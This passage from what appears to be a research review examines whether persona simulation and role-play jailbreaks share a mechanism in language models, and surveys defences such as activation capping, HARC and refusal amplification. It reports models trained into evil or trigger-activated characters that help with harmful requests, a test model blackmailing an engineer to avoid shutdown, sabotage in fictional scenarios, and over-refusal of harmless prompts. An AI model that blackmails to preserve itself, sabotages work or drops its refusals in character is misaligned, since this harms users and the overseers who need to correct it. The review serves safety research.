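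Li and colleagues checked whether steering just expressed the personality more strongly than the prompt did. They chose the steering strength at which personality ratings on everyday questions best matched those from prompting, and the cooperator's rate was still 81.8%. They also found its unsafe answers coherent and on topic. These checks rule out an exaggerated personality and garbled text as the main causes, but not a disturbance that affects refusal and leaves ordinary conversation intact.

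The low rates for steered Gemma and Qwen3.5-27B should be interpreted with similar caution. Li and colleagues used the same steering strength in every model, although activations differ greatly in size between models. *Playing Devil's Advocate* used a coefficient ten times as large for Gemma as for Qwen. Steered Gemma's average of 10.8% is almost identical to its neutral rate, so the steering may have been too weak to have an effect.

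The researchers also compared activations directly and concluded that prompting and steering work through different pathways. They cite cosines of 0.11 to 0.20, but these are the lowest values at any layer, and the averages across layers are about 0.5. Steering also moved activations three to five times as far from their starting point as prompting did, which by itself would make the two less alike. Still, the behavioural results alone show that a trait vector can be a poor substitute for a persona prompt. Experiments that steer along a trait, like Zhong and Li's, may therefore reveal little about what happens when a user asks for a character.

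### Smaller effects in another model

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that steering a trait could change a model's personality a great deal while barely affecting its refusals. They extracted vectors for both ends of each Big Five trait and tested Qwen2.5-7B on a standard set of harmful requests. Without steering, 25.3% of the requests succeeded. Steering towards an inventive personality raised the success rate to 29.8%, and towards a careless one to 29.1%. Steering towards a nervous personality lowered it to 21.1%, and towards a conventional one, which prefers routine and tradition, to 20.5%. The other six vectors changed it by 1.3 points or less.

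Steering a model toward carelessness raised its careless behaviour from 2.8 to 83.8 on a scale from 0 to 100, but attack success rose by only 3.8 points. If one representation of the speaker governed both personality and refusal, such a large personality change should have had a larger effect on attack success. Nervousness rose by 33 points while attack success fell, which does not fit Feng and colleagues' suggestion that the traits steering changes most are also the ones that weaken safety.

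Both steering studies found that steering toward nervousness is relatively safe and steering toward inventiveness relatively risky. Their results differ on conscientiousness, which had almost no effect in Qwen2.5-7B but a very large one in Llama. Qwen2.5-7B was already so conscientious that steering could barely increase the trait, and the two studies also built their steering vectors differently.

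### Survey answers and refusals under one intervention

A limited literature search found no experiment that applied the same intervention to both opinion survey answers and refusals. Feng and colleagues came closest. They tested steered models on harmful requests and also gave them a 44-item personality questionnaire, rewritten as everyday situations. Scores for most traits rose steadily with steering strength, so the same kind of vector can affect both questionnaire answers and refusals. But the questionnaire measured the traits that the vectors were built to change, so it was largely a check that the steering worked. It did not cover a simulated person's opinions on issues such as taxes or immigration.

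Gilg and colleagues used opinion questions only to read the preference direction, not to steer along it. They turned political survey items into first-person statements and placed them in the model's answer under a Democratic or a Republican persona. In Qwen, the scores of liberal and conservative statements along the direction reversed with the party. In Gemma, the two personas had unequal effects and the scores did not cleanly reverse. Steering along the direction, however, worked in Gemma and failed in Qwen. The text encoder also distinguished the political statements about as well as the models did, so this evidence is weaker than the result for harmful tasks.

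Gemma would still be a reasonable model for the missing experiment. Researchers could steer along the preference direction while a simulated Republican answers policy questions, then give the same persona harmful requests under the same steering. The policy questions would need to include statements that Republicans reject as well as ones they support. If steering made the persona agree with both, it would have increased agreement in general, and any drop in refusals might reflect the same tendency to agree. If steering strengthened both the persona's support and its opposition, and also changed refusals, that would be much better evidence that opinion simulation and role-play attacks share a mechanism.

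## Evidence from training a model's character

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so its effects carry over into every later conversation, whereas steering changes activations only while it is applied. If one representation of the speaker determines both opinions and refusals, training a model to describe itself differently should also change which requests it refuses, even if the training data contain no harmful requests.

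### Disagreeing with 66 statements

Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this prediction in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*. They trained models on 66 short statements from a public collection of personality questionnaire items. Each statement, such as "I insult people", describes someone who lacks conscientiousness, agreeableness or emotional stability. In the system prompt, they asked the model to assess itself honestly, and the correct answer was always "I do not agree with this statement".

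The researchers used latent adversarial training, which teaches an answer and also makes it hard to dislodge. A search first finds a small change δ to the model's activations that makes the model as likely as possible to agree with the statement. The training then adjusts the weights so that the model disagrees despite this change. If h stands for the activations and θ for the weights, the aim is

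min over θ of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(h + δ, θ) ]

where ε limits the size of the change and the loss is high when the model is unlikely to disagree.

Suppose a model disagrees whenever some internal score is above 0, and its score for "I insult people" is 2. If the search can lower the score by 3, the model will agree, so the training has to raise the score above 3. Merzouk and colleagues hypothesize that avoiding harm relies on some of the same internal structure. If they are right, a jailbreak that lowers the same score by 3 would also fail after the training.

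Thirty rounds of this training reduced Qwen3-8B's harmful answers to nearly zero, both for direct requests and under five automated attack methods. The model's scores on knowledge and mathematics tests barely changed. The standard version of the technique trains on 4,947 harmful requests paired with refusals, about 75 times as many examples as this version uses. Training on the personality statements also made Llama-3-8B much harder to attack.

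The results for Mistral-7B, a model with much less safety training, are more puzzling. Direct harmful requests succeeded 79% of the time before training and 33% afterwards. The success rates of two attacks that rephrase the request in ordinary language fell from 73% and 68% to 25% and 17%, and those of the other three fell from 74–81% to 1–3%. After training, direct requests worked better than any of the attacks. The training may have made Mistral respond badly to unusual prompts in general, which would lower attack success without making the model better at avoiding harm.

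A model can also resist attacks by refusing almost everything. Merzouk and colleagues checked for this with 1,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The original Qwen3-8B refused 53% of them, the model trained on personality statements refused 66%, and the model trained on harmful requests refused 99%. Refusing more often probably explains some of the safety improvement in the model trained on personality statements, but the 13-point rise looks too small to explain all of it.

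### The clause that permits refusal

The system prompt's clause about refusing was not responsible for the improvement, at least on direct harmful requests. As is customary in personality questionnaires, the clause allowed the model to decline any question that conflicted with its values, and it supplied a sentence for doing so. The model might have learned to refuse from this clause, since no other text in the procedure mentioned refusing. But when Merzouk and colleagues removed it and retrained the model, direct harmful requests succeeded 4% of the time, which is within the normal variation between runs.

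Other versions of the training are harder to reconcile with the personality explanation. In one, the researchers reversed the answers, so that the model learned to agree with "I insult people" and disagree with "I love to help others". If survey simulation and role-play jailbreaks used the same mechanism, this model should have become less safe, but the success rate of attacks on it also fell to 5% or less. The same happened when they shuffled the answers at random and when they used traits unrelated to safety, such as artistic interests.

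These versions show that latent adversarial training can lower attack success whatever personality it teaches. They don't show that an unpleasant character is safe, because they severely damaged the models' general abilities, and a model that can no longer answer ordinary questions can't give much help with harmful ones either. The content of the statements mainly affected how much ability the model kept. When attack success was matched at 5%, the main version scored at least 19% higher than the alternatives on a short test of general knowledge.

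The main version also had the same correct answer for every statement, so a model could learn to reject whatever it is shown without learning anything about personality. A version trained only to agree with desirable statements had similar attack success, which counts against this explanation, though it lost more of its general ability. A more direct control would pair 66 morally neutral statements, such as ones about food or music, with the answer "I do not agree". If attack success fell as far and the model stayed as capable, the improvement would have little to do with character.

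This is the most direct link so far between answering a questionnaire and refusing a request, but it was tested in only one direction. Merzouk and colleagues trained models on the questionnaire and measured refusal. They did not check whether the training also changed the models' answers to other questionnaires or their simulations of survey respondents.

### Training a worse character

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) ran roughly the reverse experiment in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The Dark Triad is psychologists' term for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Training on as few as 36 questionnaire items shifted a model's answers on a separate 27-item questionnaire and its choices in text versions of behavioural tests. The changes resembled the differences the researchers had found between higher- and lower-scoring people in a sample of 318. The models had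 evidently learned more than the answers to the 36 items, although training a model to agree with unpleasant statements on one questionnaire is likely to make it agree with them on another.

A model can also develop a harmful character without any training on personality. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. OpenAI's 2025 study of this effect, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, identified the "toxic persona" feature, which can raise or lower GPT-4o's misbehaviour. As Lulla and colleagues summarise it, narrow fine-tuning can activate "bad persona" features and so affect the model's reasoning on unrelated matters.

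Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, compared training on a character with training on incorrect advice. They had GPT-5 answer ordinary questions about health, careers and car maintenance as an evil assistant, a sycophantic one, or a "hallucinating" one that confidently makes things up. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on the answers. Training on the evil answers caused much more misbehaviour than training on incorrect advice, which caused almost none. Training on the evil answers also left scores on a general knowledge test nearly unchanged, while incorrect advice lowered them.

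The models almost never misbehaved after incorrect advice, which is surprising because earlier studies had found that wrong answers alone could make a model toxic. The scoring may partly explain this, since it counted only a clear intent to harm or control people, or support for illegal or unethical acts. The evil answers were also openly malicious, so the models had less to infer from them than from insecure code.

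### Attacks that match the trained character

Su and colleagues next gave the original and fine-tuned models 100 harmful requests, framed to suit each character's disposition. An attack counted as successful only if the answer would be of practical use. The success rates were:

| Character | Llama, original | Llama, fine-tuned | Qwen, original | Qwen, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 1% | 76% | 0% | 81% |
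| Sycophantic | 0% | 56% | 0% | 45% |
| Hallucinating | 0% | 72% | 0% | 81% |

The single-speaker account predicts the rise under the evil character, but the rise under the hallucinating character is much harder to explain that way. Someone who makes up facts has no particular reason to help with a crime, and invented instructions should often be useless. Yet in Qwen, the hallucinating character was as easy to attack as the evil one.

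Fine-tuning itself may be part of the explanation, because even harmless training data can weaken refusal. The comparison needs a model fine-tuned on ordinary, correct answers to the same questions and attacked with the same prompts. It also needs mismatched pairs, such as an attack written for the sycophantic character but used on the evil one. If mismatched attacks worked equally well, the training would have weakened refusal in general instead of giving the attack a character to activate.

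A second experiment deals with part of this problem. Su and colleagues trained models on 500 examples with a rare word or short phrase before the question and an answer in character, and on 500 with no such trigger and a normal answer. The models learned to switch between the two kinds of answer. When the researchers combined the trigger with a prompt that suited the character, attacks succeeded 44 to 95% of the time. Without the trigger, the same models refused 92 to 97% of harmful requests, so fine-tuning had not removed their ability to refuse. The figures do not separate the effect of the trigger from that of the prompt, which would require testing each without the other.

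In Qwen, successful attacks also had larger projections onto the persona vector for evil than failed direct requests did. But this compares harmful answers with refusals, and the researchers averaged the activations over the answers themselves. The text of a harmful answer could produce a large projection whatever caused the model to write it. Su and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. Measuring the projection just before the answer begins would be more informative.

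### Blocking the change during training

Chen and colleagues' work on persona vectors includes a better test of whether moving along a vector changes a model's character. According to Anthropic, the researchers built training sets that made models more evil, sycophantic or prone to invent facts. One set contained only maths problems with wrong answers, and it still increased all three traits.

Steering against the relevant vector after training reversed the change but made the models less capable. The researchers then added the unwanted vector during training and removed it afterwards. If fitting the training data requires a shift of 5 units along the "evil" vector, for example, and steering supplies all 5, then the weights don't have to change to produce the shift, and it disappears when the steering stops. This "preventative steering" kept the models' behaviour good with little or no loss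 of general ability. Movement along the vector was probably part of the cause of the trait, since blocking it largely prevented the trait from appearing.

The vectors also helped predict the effect of training data. In a large collection of real conversations, the samples that most strongly activated the sycophancy vector produced the most sycophantic models. Some of these samples contained requests for romantic or sexual role-play, which another language model had not flagged as sycophantic. Training on conversations in which a model plays a character on request can therefore affect the Assistant persona. However, the reported outcomes are traits and general ability, so it is unknown whether preventative steering would also preserve refusals.

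### Questionnaires and jailbreaks in the same models

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless material, including school mathematics and legal questions, and compared six training objectives. An objective is the quantity that training is meant to improve, such as the probability of the example answers. After this training, they tested the models on five jailbreak prompts, two of which involve playing a character, and also on questions that measure agreement with Dark Triad traits.

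With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, Llama-3.1-8B became more vulnerable to a well-known character attack and agreed more with Dark Triad statements as training on mathematics continued. A shared mechanism would explain both changes, but so would two unrelated effects of the training.

In inoculation prompting, some training prompts explicitly ask for a bad behaviour, so that the model associates the behaviour with the request. Vennemeyer and colleagues report that this limited the growth in vulnerability but not the drift in questionnaire answers, which closely followed the drift under ordinary fine-tuning. They suggest that the method helps when a prompt resembles a known failure, and that a plain questionnaire contains nothing to trigger that protection.

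The results do not fully support this account. Averaged over all five jailbreaks and all amounts of mathematics training, the attacks succeeded 10.1% of the time after inoculation prompting and 8.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, a difference that could be due to chance. The claimed advantage of inoculation prompting appears with longer training and under particular attacks. A method that penalises the model for moving away from its original outputs had the highest average attack success, 11.5%, yet produced almost no drift on the questionnaire. Whichever figures one uses, questionnaire answers and vulnerability to jailbreaks did not always change together.

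This is evidence against the simplest single-speaker account, in which one variable determines both. It is weaker evidence about surveys of simulated people, because the models answered the questionnaire as themselves. Narcissism and manipulativeness also differ from views on taxes, and a model's representations of those traits might be more closely tied to its safety training.

### Making a character the default

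Developers use character training to give the Assistant persona lasting traits such as curiosity. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a version that anyone can use. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a sarcastic, a loving and a malicious one. A larger model answered questions in character, and the researchers trained three small models to favor its answers over their own. Each small model then generated 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on those too.

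The researchers told each model to choose silently between two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and had another model judge which one it had adopted. Repeating this 25,000 times gave a ranking of about 150 traits. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving character. Traits opposed to the desired ones also became less common, even though the statements mostly described what the character should be like. The training thus changed the character as a whole, as expected under the persona selection model.

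Maiya and colleagues also tested whether the models were only acting. They told the models to stop role-playing and answer naturally, then checked whether a classifier could still recognise the character. Models given the character in a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant, while the trained models mostly stayed in character. In a further test, the original model wrote the first reply and the trained model wrote the second. Recognition of the character in the second reply scored 0.86 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.66 to 0.84 for models trained without the self-written material.

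A trained character therefore behaves more like a new Assistant than like a role the Assistant plays. This limits how far results from training apply to opinion simulation and role-play attacks, which both assign a character in the prompt. If training replaces the Assistant but prompting leaves it in place, a link between character and refusal that appears under training may not appear under prompting.

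These tests measure how robustly a model stays in character, not how robustly it refuses harmful requests. One published example bears on refusal. Asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama-3.1-8B declined in one sentence. Five trained versions also declined, but the sarcastic one teased the user about becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, and the poetic one wrote about rivers carving stone. The character changed how the model refused but not whether it did. If this were common, it would favour the view that refusal comes from a separate mechanism and the character supplies the wording. But this is a single question put to mostly well-meaning characters, and the evil character of Su and colleagues suggests that a malicious one could behave very differently.

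### How far a trained character spreads

A change in the speaker should affect situations that look nothing like the training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied this using fictional scenarios in which an AI can serve its goals by acting unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across three such scenarios.

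Training on thousands of similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%. The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. This produced the same improvement with about 1/28 as much text, and the model also did better on a broader test of misbehaviour. Giving advice in a chat is very different from acting alone with access to a company's email, so the training must have changed something general.

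The researchers also trained a set of experimental models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and act. Models that gave better answers to open questions about values also blackmailed less. A shared persona mechanism would produce a similar link between opinions and conduct, but the models learned both from the same documents. They were also trained on different amounts of text, and training on more of it could have improved both.

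In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The researchers picked the other names at random, so the names gave no information about temperament, politics or willingness to break rules. This result favours the departure account, which attributes such behaviour to leaving the Assistant persona. Changing only the name is close to the name-only persona that Bose proposed, although the outcome here was sabotage in a story and not compliance with a user's request.

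Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, was less hopeful, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The assessments differ partly because Kutasov and colleagues concentrate on the methods that worked best and used older models, whereas Lindsey gives an overall judgement from a period in which Claude and other systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems. Kutasov and colleagues also found a narrow effect when training on near copies of the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

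Narrow effects are hard for the single-speaker account to explain, since a change to the one speaker should appear everywhere that speaker does. A defender could reply that the training did change Claude's character, but that the model isn't always playing Claude. Kutasov and colleagues have some evidence for this. Their models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. But the reply could be used to explain any result. To test it, a researcher would need to measure whether the model has stopped playing the Assistant in the contexts where the training fails, for example with the Assistant Axis.

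### Separate mechanisms in one set of weights

Even a broad effect of training would not establish a shared mechanism. Fine-tuning can adjust weights throughout a network, so the same examples may alter several mechanisms at once. Suppose each round of training raises a model's Dark Triad score by 2 points through one set of weights and its attack success by 3 points through another. Across saved versions of the model, the two measures would have a correlation of 1, even though neither affects the other. Cases in which training changes only one measure are more informative, because they show that the two can change independently.

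Preventative steering could test this properly. Researchers could fine-tune a model on malicious answers twice, once normally and once while adding the persona vector for evil, and then try the same attacks on both versions. If adding the vector prevented the change in character but attacks still became more successful, the training would have weakened refusal by another route. If it prevented both, researchers would need to show that a random vector of the same length did not do the same before attributing the effect to the persona vector. They should also have both models simulate Republicans and Democrats on an ordinary opinion survey, because none of these training studies checked whether a change in the model's own character alters the people it portrays.

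## Defences that hold across personas

A persona-robust defence keeps a model refusing harmful requests whichever character it is playing, without changing harmless simulation. Under such a defence, a simulated Ohio Republican would refuse to help with a burglary as reliably as the default Assistant does, but would answer a question about Social Security as it did before the defence was added. Turning every character back into the Assistant would preserve the refusals but prevent the simulation.

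Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Intent from Role*, put the first condition into symbols. For every persona p and every harmful request q, an ideally aligned model satisfies

P(safe answer | p, q) ≈ P(safe answer | q)

They call this the structural separation hypothesis, although it describes a goal and not how current models behave. The second condition can take a similar form. For every persona p, harmless question q and possible answer a,

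P(a | p, q, with the defence) ≈ P(a | p, q, without it)

*Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models with an assigned persona at first followed more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones than the same models without a persona. As conversations went on, they refused more of the harmful requests and became more like the models without a persona. But in conversations directed at the persona, they also refused more harmless requests over time, so a test of first replies alone could miss some of these refusals.

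### What each account predicts

Developers can anchor the model to the Assistant persona, strengthen refusal directly, or tie refusal more closely to the model's recognition of harm. The four accounts of the mechanism predict different results:

| Account | Anchoring the Assistant | Strengthening refusal | Tying refusal to recognised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single speaker | Stops attacks, but pulls survey opinions towards the Assistant's | Makes the speaker more cautious, so opinions may shift too | Fails if the character does not regard the act as harmful |
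| Departure | Stops attacks, but makes respondents less distinct | Offsets the effect of leaving the Assistant, with little change in opinions | Stops attacks, with little change in opinions |
| Second-order simulation | Stops only attacks that displace the Assistant, with little effect on surveys | Stops attacks, but may also block acceptable fiction | Stops harmful performances, with little effect on surveys |
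| Task framing | Does little against attacks | Stops attacks whatever the character, but may block harmless tasks | Stops attacks if the framing leaves the harm recognisable |

Tying refusal to recognised harm looks promising under all four accounts, as long as the model still recognises harm while in character.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues developed an anchoring defence called activation capping, which sets a minimum for how Assistant-like an activation can be. It uses the Assistant Axis, the direction from the average role-played character to the default Assistant. If h is an activation, v the axis scaled to length 1 and τ the floor, the new activation is

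h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If the floor is 2.0, capping raises a projection of 1.2 to 2.0 by adding 0.8 along the axis, and leaves a projection of 2.5 unchanged. Ordinary steering would shift both activations by the same amount. Capping also doesn't change the components of an activation perpendicular to the axis, so two characters can still differ in those components at the layer of the edit.

Capping a single layer had too little effect, so Lu and colleagues capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, all in the later half of each network. This reduced harmful answers to persona attacks by nearly 60%. Given the attacks' success rates without a defence, that reduction would still leave roughly 26 to 35% of them successful.

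Scores barely changed on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers used these same benchmarks to choose the layers and the floor, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic. None of the benchmarks involved simulating opinions, so a model could keep its scores even if all its simulated Republicans moved towards the Assistant's politics.

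How much capping would affect a survey depends on where respondents fall relative to the floor, and this is hard to work out from the published description. Lu and colleagues set the floor at the 25th percentile of projections from 912,000 answers by the Assistant and many other characters. Taken literally, this leaves three quarters of those answers unchanged, and perhaps most ordinary survey respondents too. But they also report that the default Assistant's average projection is at about the same point. If the Assistant is near one end of the axis, as their map of roles suggests, a floor there would raise the projections of almost every character.

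### A floor set in English

A floor that suits English can also interfere with ordinary conversation in other languages. In November 2026, Yoo and colleagues reported that, in the layers Lu and colleagues had capped, Qwen 3 32B's default state was above the English floor only in English. It was below the floor in the other 30 languages they tested, so capping would change the model's activations even when nobody had asked it to play a character.

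The correction would be largest for languages with little text on the web. Across the languages, the rank correlation between a language's share of web pages and its default position on the English axis was 0.831. An international survey with simulated respondents could therefore show differences between countries that came partly from the defence.

Yoo and colleagues measured activations but did not test how capping changes answers in each language. A low projection may also mean different things in different languages. Qwen fully took on its assigned roles in 82.4% of answers in well-resourced languages but in only 37.9% in poorly resourced ones, even though its default state in the poorly resourced languages was closer to the role-playing end of the axis. This makes it doubtful that a low projection always means the model has left the Assistant persona.

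The researchers suggest setting the floor separately for each language. Their steering tests indicate that the choice of axis matters less than the floor. Steering away from the Assistant along a language's own axis produced only 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than steering along the English axis. Strong steering towards the Assistant worked about equally well along either axis.

### Amplifying refusal and suppressing the persona

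*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, September 2026) describes a defence that changes refusal and persona separately. Bosco and Srinivasan worked mainly with Falcon-Mamba-7B, which carries information forward in a running internal state and does not use attention. A probe first checks whether the prompt is harmful. If it is, the defence adds the refusal direction throughout the answer.

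Adding refusal alone worked well against some attacks but not against role-play. In 169 of 200 answers to a role-play attack, the model opened with a disclaimer that sounded like a refusal, compared with 13 without the defence. Yet 30% of the answers were still harmful, because the model sometimes followed its disclaimer with the help it had seemed to refuse. Bosco and Srinivasan think the persona in the prompt keeps pulling the model back into character as it writes.

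They therefore also removed a persona direction, the change that the role-play text makes to the activations of a harmful request. They tested each part of the defence separately, using a simpler version that edits one layer. They made a similar comparison for a stronger persona attack on Mistral-7B, an ordinary attention-based model. Attack success was as follows:

| Intervention | Falcon-Mamba, role-play attack | Mistral, stronger persona attack |
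|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 97.0% |
| Suppress the persona only | 79.5% | 96.0% |
| Amplify refusal only | 38.0% | 77.0% |
| Both | 17.5% | 5.0% |

In Falcon-Mamba, suppressing the persona reduced the odds of a successful attack by 12% on its own, but by 65% once refusal was amplified. The persona's effect therefore depended on what else was present, as Chowdhury and colleagues also found when they added and removed parts of a role-play prompt. A pure task-framing account would not predict this. The "persona direction" came from the whole role-play text, though, so it may include the scenario and instructions as well as the character. Removing a random direction while amplifying refusal would show how much of the improvement is specific to the persona direction.

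The combined defence does not work reliably across models. On the ordinary role-play attack, it reduced Mistral's rate only from 86.0% to 51.0%, and the method failed in RWKV-6 and Zamba2, two models with different designs. Bosco and Srinivasan say it needs calibrating for each model.

The results also depended on where in the network they edited the activations. For the stronger attack on Mistral, the persona and refusal directions had a cosine of −0.02 in the output of the attention step, but 0.76 in the activation that accumulates from layer to layer. If a defence adds refusal and then removes the persona, the share of the added refusal that remains is

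1 − cos²

This is almost 100% at the first location but only 42% at the second. The combined defence worked at the first location, but every attack succeeded at the second. Persona and refusal can therefore look separate or closely related in the same model, depending on where researchers measure them.

For harmless simulation, the most important part of this defence is the probe that triggers it. When Bosco and Srinivasan amplified refusal for every prompt, Falcon-Mamba refused 86.0% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The rate was 12.0%, the same as with no defence, when they amplified refusal only for prompts the probe flagged as attacks. The defence should therefore not affect a simulated survey respondent unless the probe wrongly flags the survey.

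In both attention-based models that researchers tested, a probe trained only on plain requests flagged every harmless prompt placed inside a jailbreak template, because it had learned to detect the template rather than the harm. Adding harmless prompts in such templates to the training data solved the problem in most cases. Training on harmless survey personas should help in the same way. In a direct comparison on another attack, returning a fixed refusal whenever the probe fired worked as well as amplifying refusal, so steering toward refusal may add little once a good detector is in place.

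### Tying refusal to recognised harm

Chua and colleagues use fine-tuning to make recognition of harm and refusal occur together. Their method, HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), responds to their finding that a character attack can suppress refusal while leaving the harm signal intact. For a harmful request, let a be the cosine between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction. Let b be the cosine between the activation just after the request and the refusal direction. With a target m for both, the training penalty is

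max(0, m − a) + max(0, m − b)

If m is 0.5, a request with a harm signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1 receives a penalty of 0 + 0.4, so the training strengthens refusal and leaves the harm signal alone. For harmless requests, the penalty applies to any positive value of either signal. HARC also applies these penalties to the first 32 tokens of the answer, in case the harm signal appears only after the model has started to comply. Another term keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

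The penalty treats harm recognition and refusal separately, so it does not require the first to cause the second. There is still some evidence that the two became linked. After training, their directions were more similar, and the activations for the character attack had moved into the region of plain harmful requests.

HARC cut the average success rate of four attacks from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. It also reduced refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 10.9% to 3.5% in Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% in Qwen. Simply training Llama to refuse on the same examples reduced attack success to 15.7% but raised these mistaken refusals to 23.9%. Some of the repairs that Chowdhury and colleagues tested also increased mistaken refusals.

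The four attacks used to measure success did not include the character attack. The closest was DeepInception, which places a request inside a fictional scene, and its success rate fell to 1.0% in both models. HARC was much less effective against an attack that hides the request in code, which still succeeded 29.0% of the time in Llama and 34.0% in Qwen. Chua and colleagues explain that the models hardly represent these requests as harmful, so the training has little to strengthen. A persona that changed what the model represents as harmful could cause a similar problem.

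About 160 harmful training examples were enough to undo HARC, and the researchers did not test it against prompts designed specifically to defeat it. They tested the model's general ability in knowledge, mathematics, programming, instruction following and conversation, but not how well it simulates people.

### Training characters to share one standard

Li, Wen and colleagues train a model to keep refusing harmful requests when its persona changes. Their method, Persona-Invariant Consistency Learning, treats the model's answers without a persona as correct and penalises the model when its answers under a persona depart from them. It also trains on pairs of safe and unsafe answers given under a persona, and on ordinary helpful answers to limit needless refusals.

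The researchers tested the method on personas from a different source than those used in training. Attack success fell from 60.1% to 5.4% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 30.2% to 5.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. Without the consistency penalty, the rates were still only 9.9% and 7.2%, so most of the improvement came from the example answers. The average refusal rate for harmless requests also rose, from 5.4% to 9.1% in Qwen and from 12.8% to 17.9% in Llama.

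This study came closest to checking both conditions for a persona-robust defence, because it also measured role-playing. On CharacterEval, a benchmark that scores role-played dialogue, Qwen's average score for character consistency fell from 2.833 to 2.823 and Llama's from 2.692 to 2.632. Training the models to refuse regardless of persona therefore did not noticeably impair their role-playing. This is evidence against the simplest single-speaker account, under which such a large change in refusal should have changed the characters too.

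However, CharacterEval does not measure whether a simulated population has realistic opinions. Every respondent could stay in character while giving the same answer to a question about taxes. The method also relies on separating harmful requests from harmless ones, which is difficult for some survey questions. When asked whether domestic violence is ever justified, some respondents would give a harmful opinion, which the survey needs to record. If the training treated this question as harmful, it would push every respondent towards the Assistant's answer.

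Another approach changes the model's default character. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) proposes fine-tuning a "safe role" into the model, so that role-playing protects against attacks. The paper distinguishes this approach from SaRFT, an earlier method concerned with the safety risks of fine-tuning models for role-play. A safe default role could still fail when a user assigns a different one, so it needs the same tests as any other defence.

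### When a probe misreads a character

Several of these defences rely on a fixed direction for harm, but personas can change what a fixed direction measures. Kozlowski and colleagues tested this by training probes for truth and morality on uncontroversial statements with no persona, then applying them to Llama-3.1-8B under a liberal and a conservative persona.

On uncontroversial statements, the probes remained accurate under both personas, except that a truth probe built from a few interpretable features fell from 97 to 88% accuracy under the conservative persona. On controversial issues, the probes' results differed greatly between personas. For moral positions that conservatives usually support, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3 to 21% under the liberal persona and 67 to 97% under the conservative one, depending on the probe.

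If a persona changes the activation x by d, the score of a linear probe with weights w changes by w · d. For example, a statement that scores 1.5 without a persona will score −0.5 if the persona contributes −2, so the same probe will reverse its classification of the statement.

Whether this is an error depends on what the probe is for. The new reading may be correct if researchers want to know what the character would consider acceptable. But a safety monitor needs to measure whether an answer meets the developer's standards, and for that purpose the reading is wrong because it reflects the character's judgement instead.

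The political personas did not change how the probes scored ordinary wrongdoing, and Chowdhury and colleagues found that most of the harm signal remains at the request itself when the model plays a professional. Both results are reassuring for monitors that look for serious harm, but none of these characters approves of harm. Under an evil persona, the preference direction in Gemma-3-27B reversed its ranking of harmful and harmless answers, and *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* warns that other safety probes could fail in a similar way. Developers could train a harm probe on many characters, including some who approve of harm, and test it on characters left out of training.

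### The cost to simulated people

Activation capping is the defence most likely to impair survey personas, because it acts on every character below the floor, whether or not the request is harmful. Always amplifying refusal would probably leave many survey questions unanswered. Defences that act only on recognised harm should do less damage, mostly on sensitive questions and unpleasant respondents. These are predictions, because none of the studies of these defences reports opinion survey results with and without the defence.

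Other experiments suggest what anchoring could do. When Danilov and colleagues suppressed the features for immersed role-play in a small Gemma model, its characters became much simpler. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied models that play chatbot users. They computed a direction from the Assistant's perspective on a conversation to the user's, then steered Qwen 3.5 9B along it while the model wrote a user's request.

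A language model rated how much each request resembled a real user's, on a scale from 1 to 5 that rewarded short, informal messages. The average rating was 1.51 without steering, 3.76 with steering towards the user and 1.05 with steering towards the Assistant. The drop from 1.51 to 1.05 is small partly because the lowest possible rating is 1. The test measured style, not opinions, and used a steering direction other than the Assistant Axis, but it shows that steering a model towards the Assistant can make a simulated person less realistic.

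Steering the model back towards the user would not necessarily fix this. In simulated tutoring sessions, such steering exaggerated the behaviours the prompt asked for by an average of 17.9 percentage points compared with real users. It could also override the profiles of individual users. This produced a more typical user, but a survey needs many different people.

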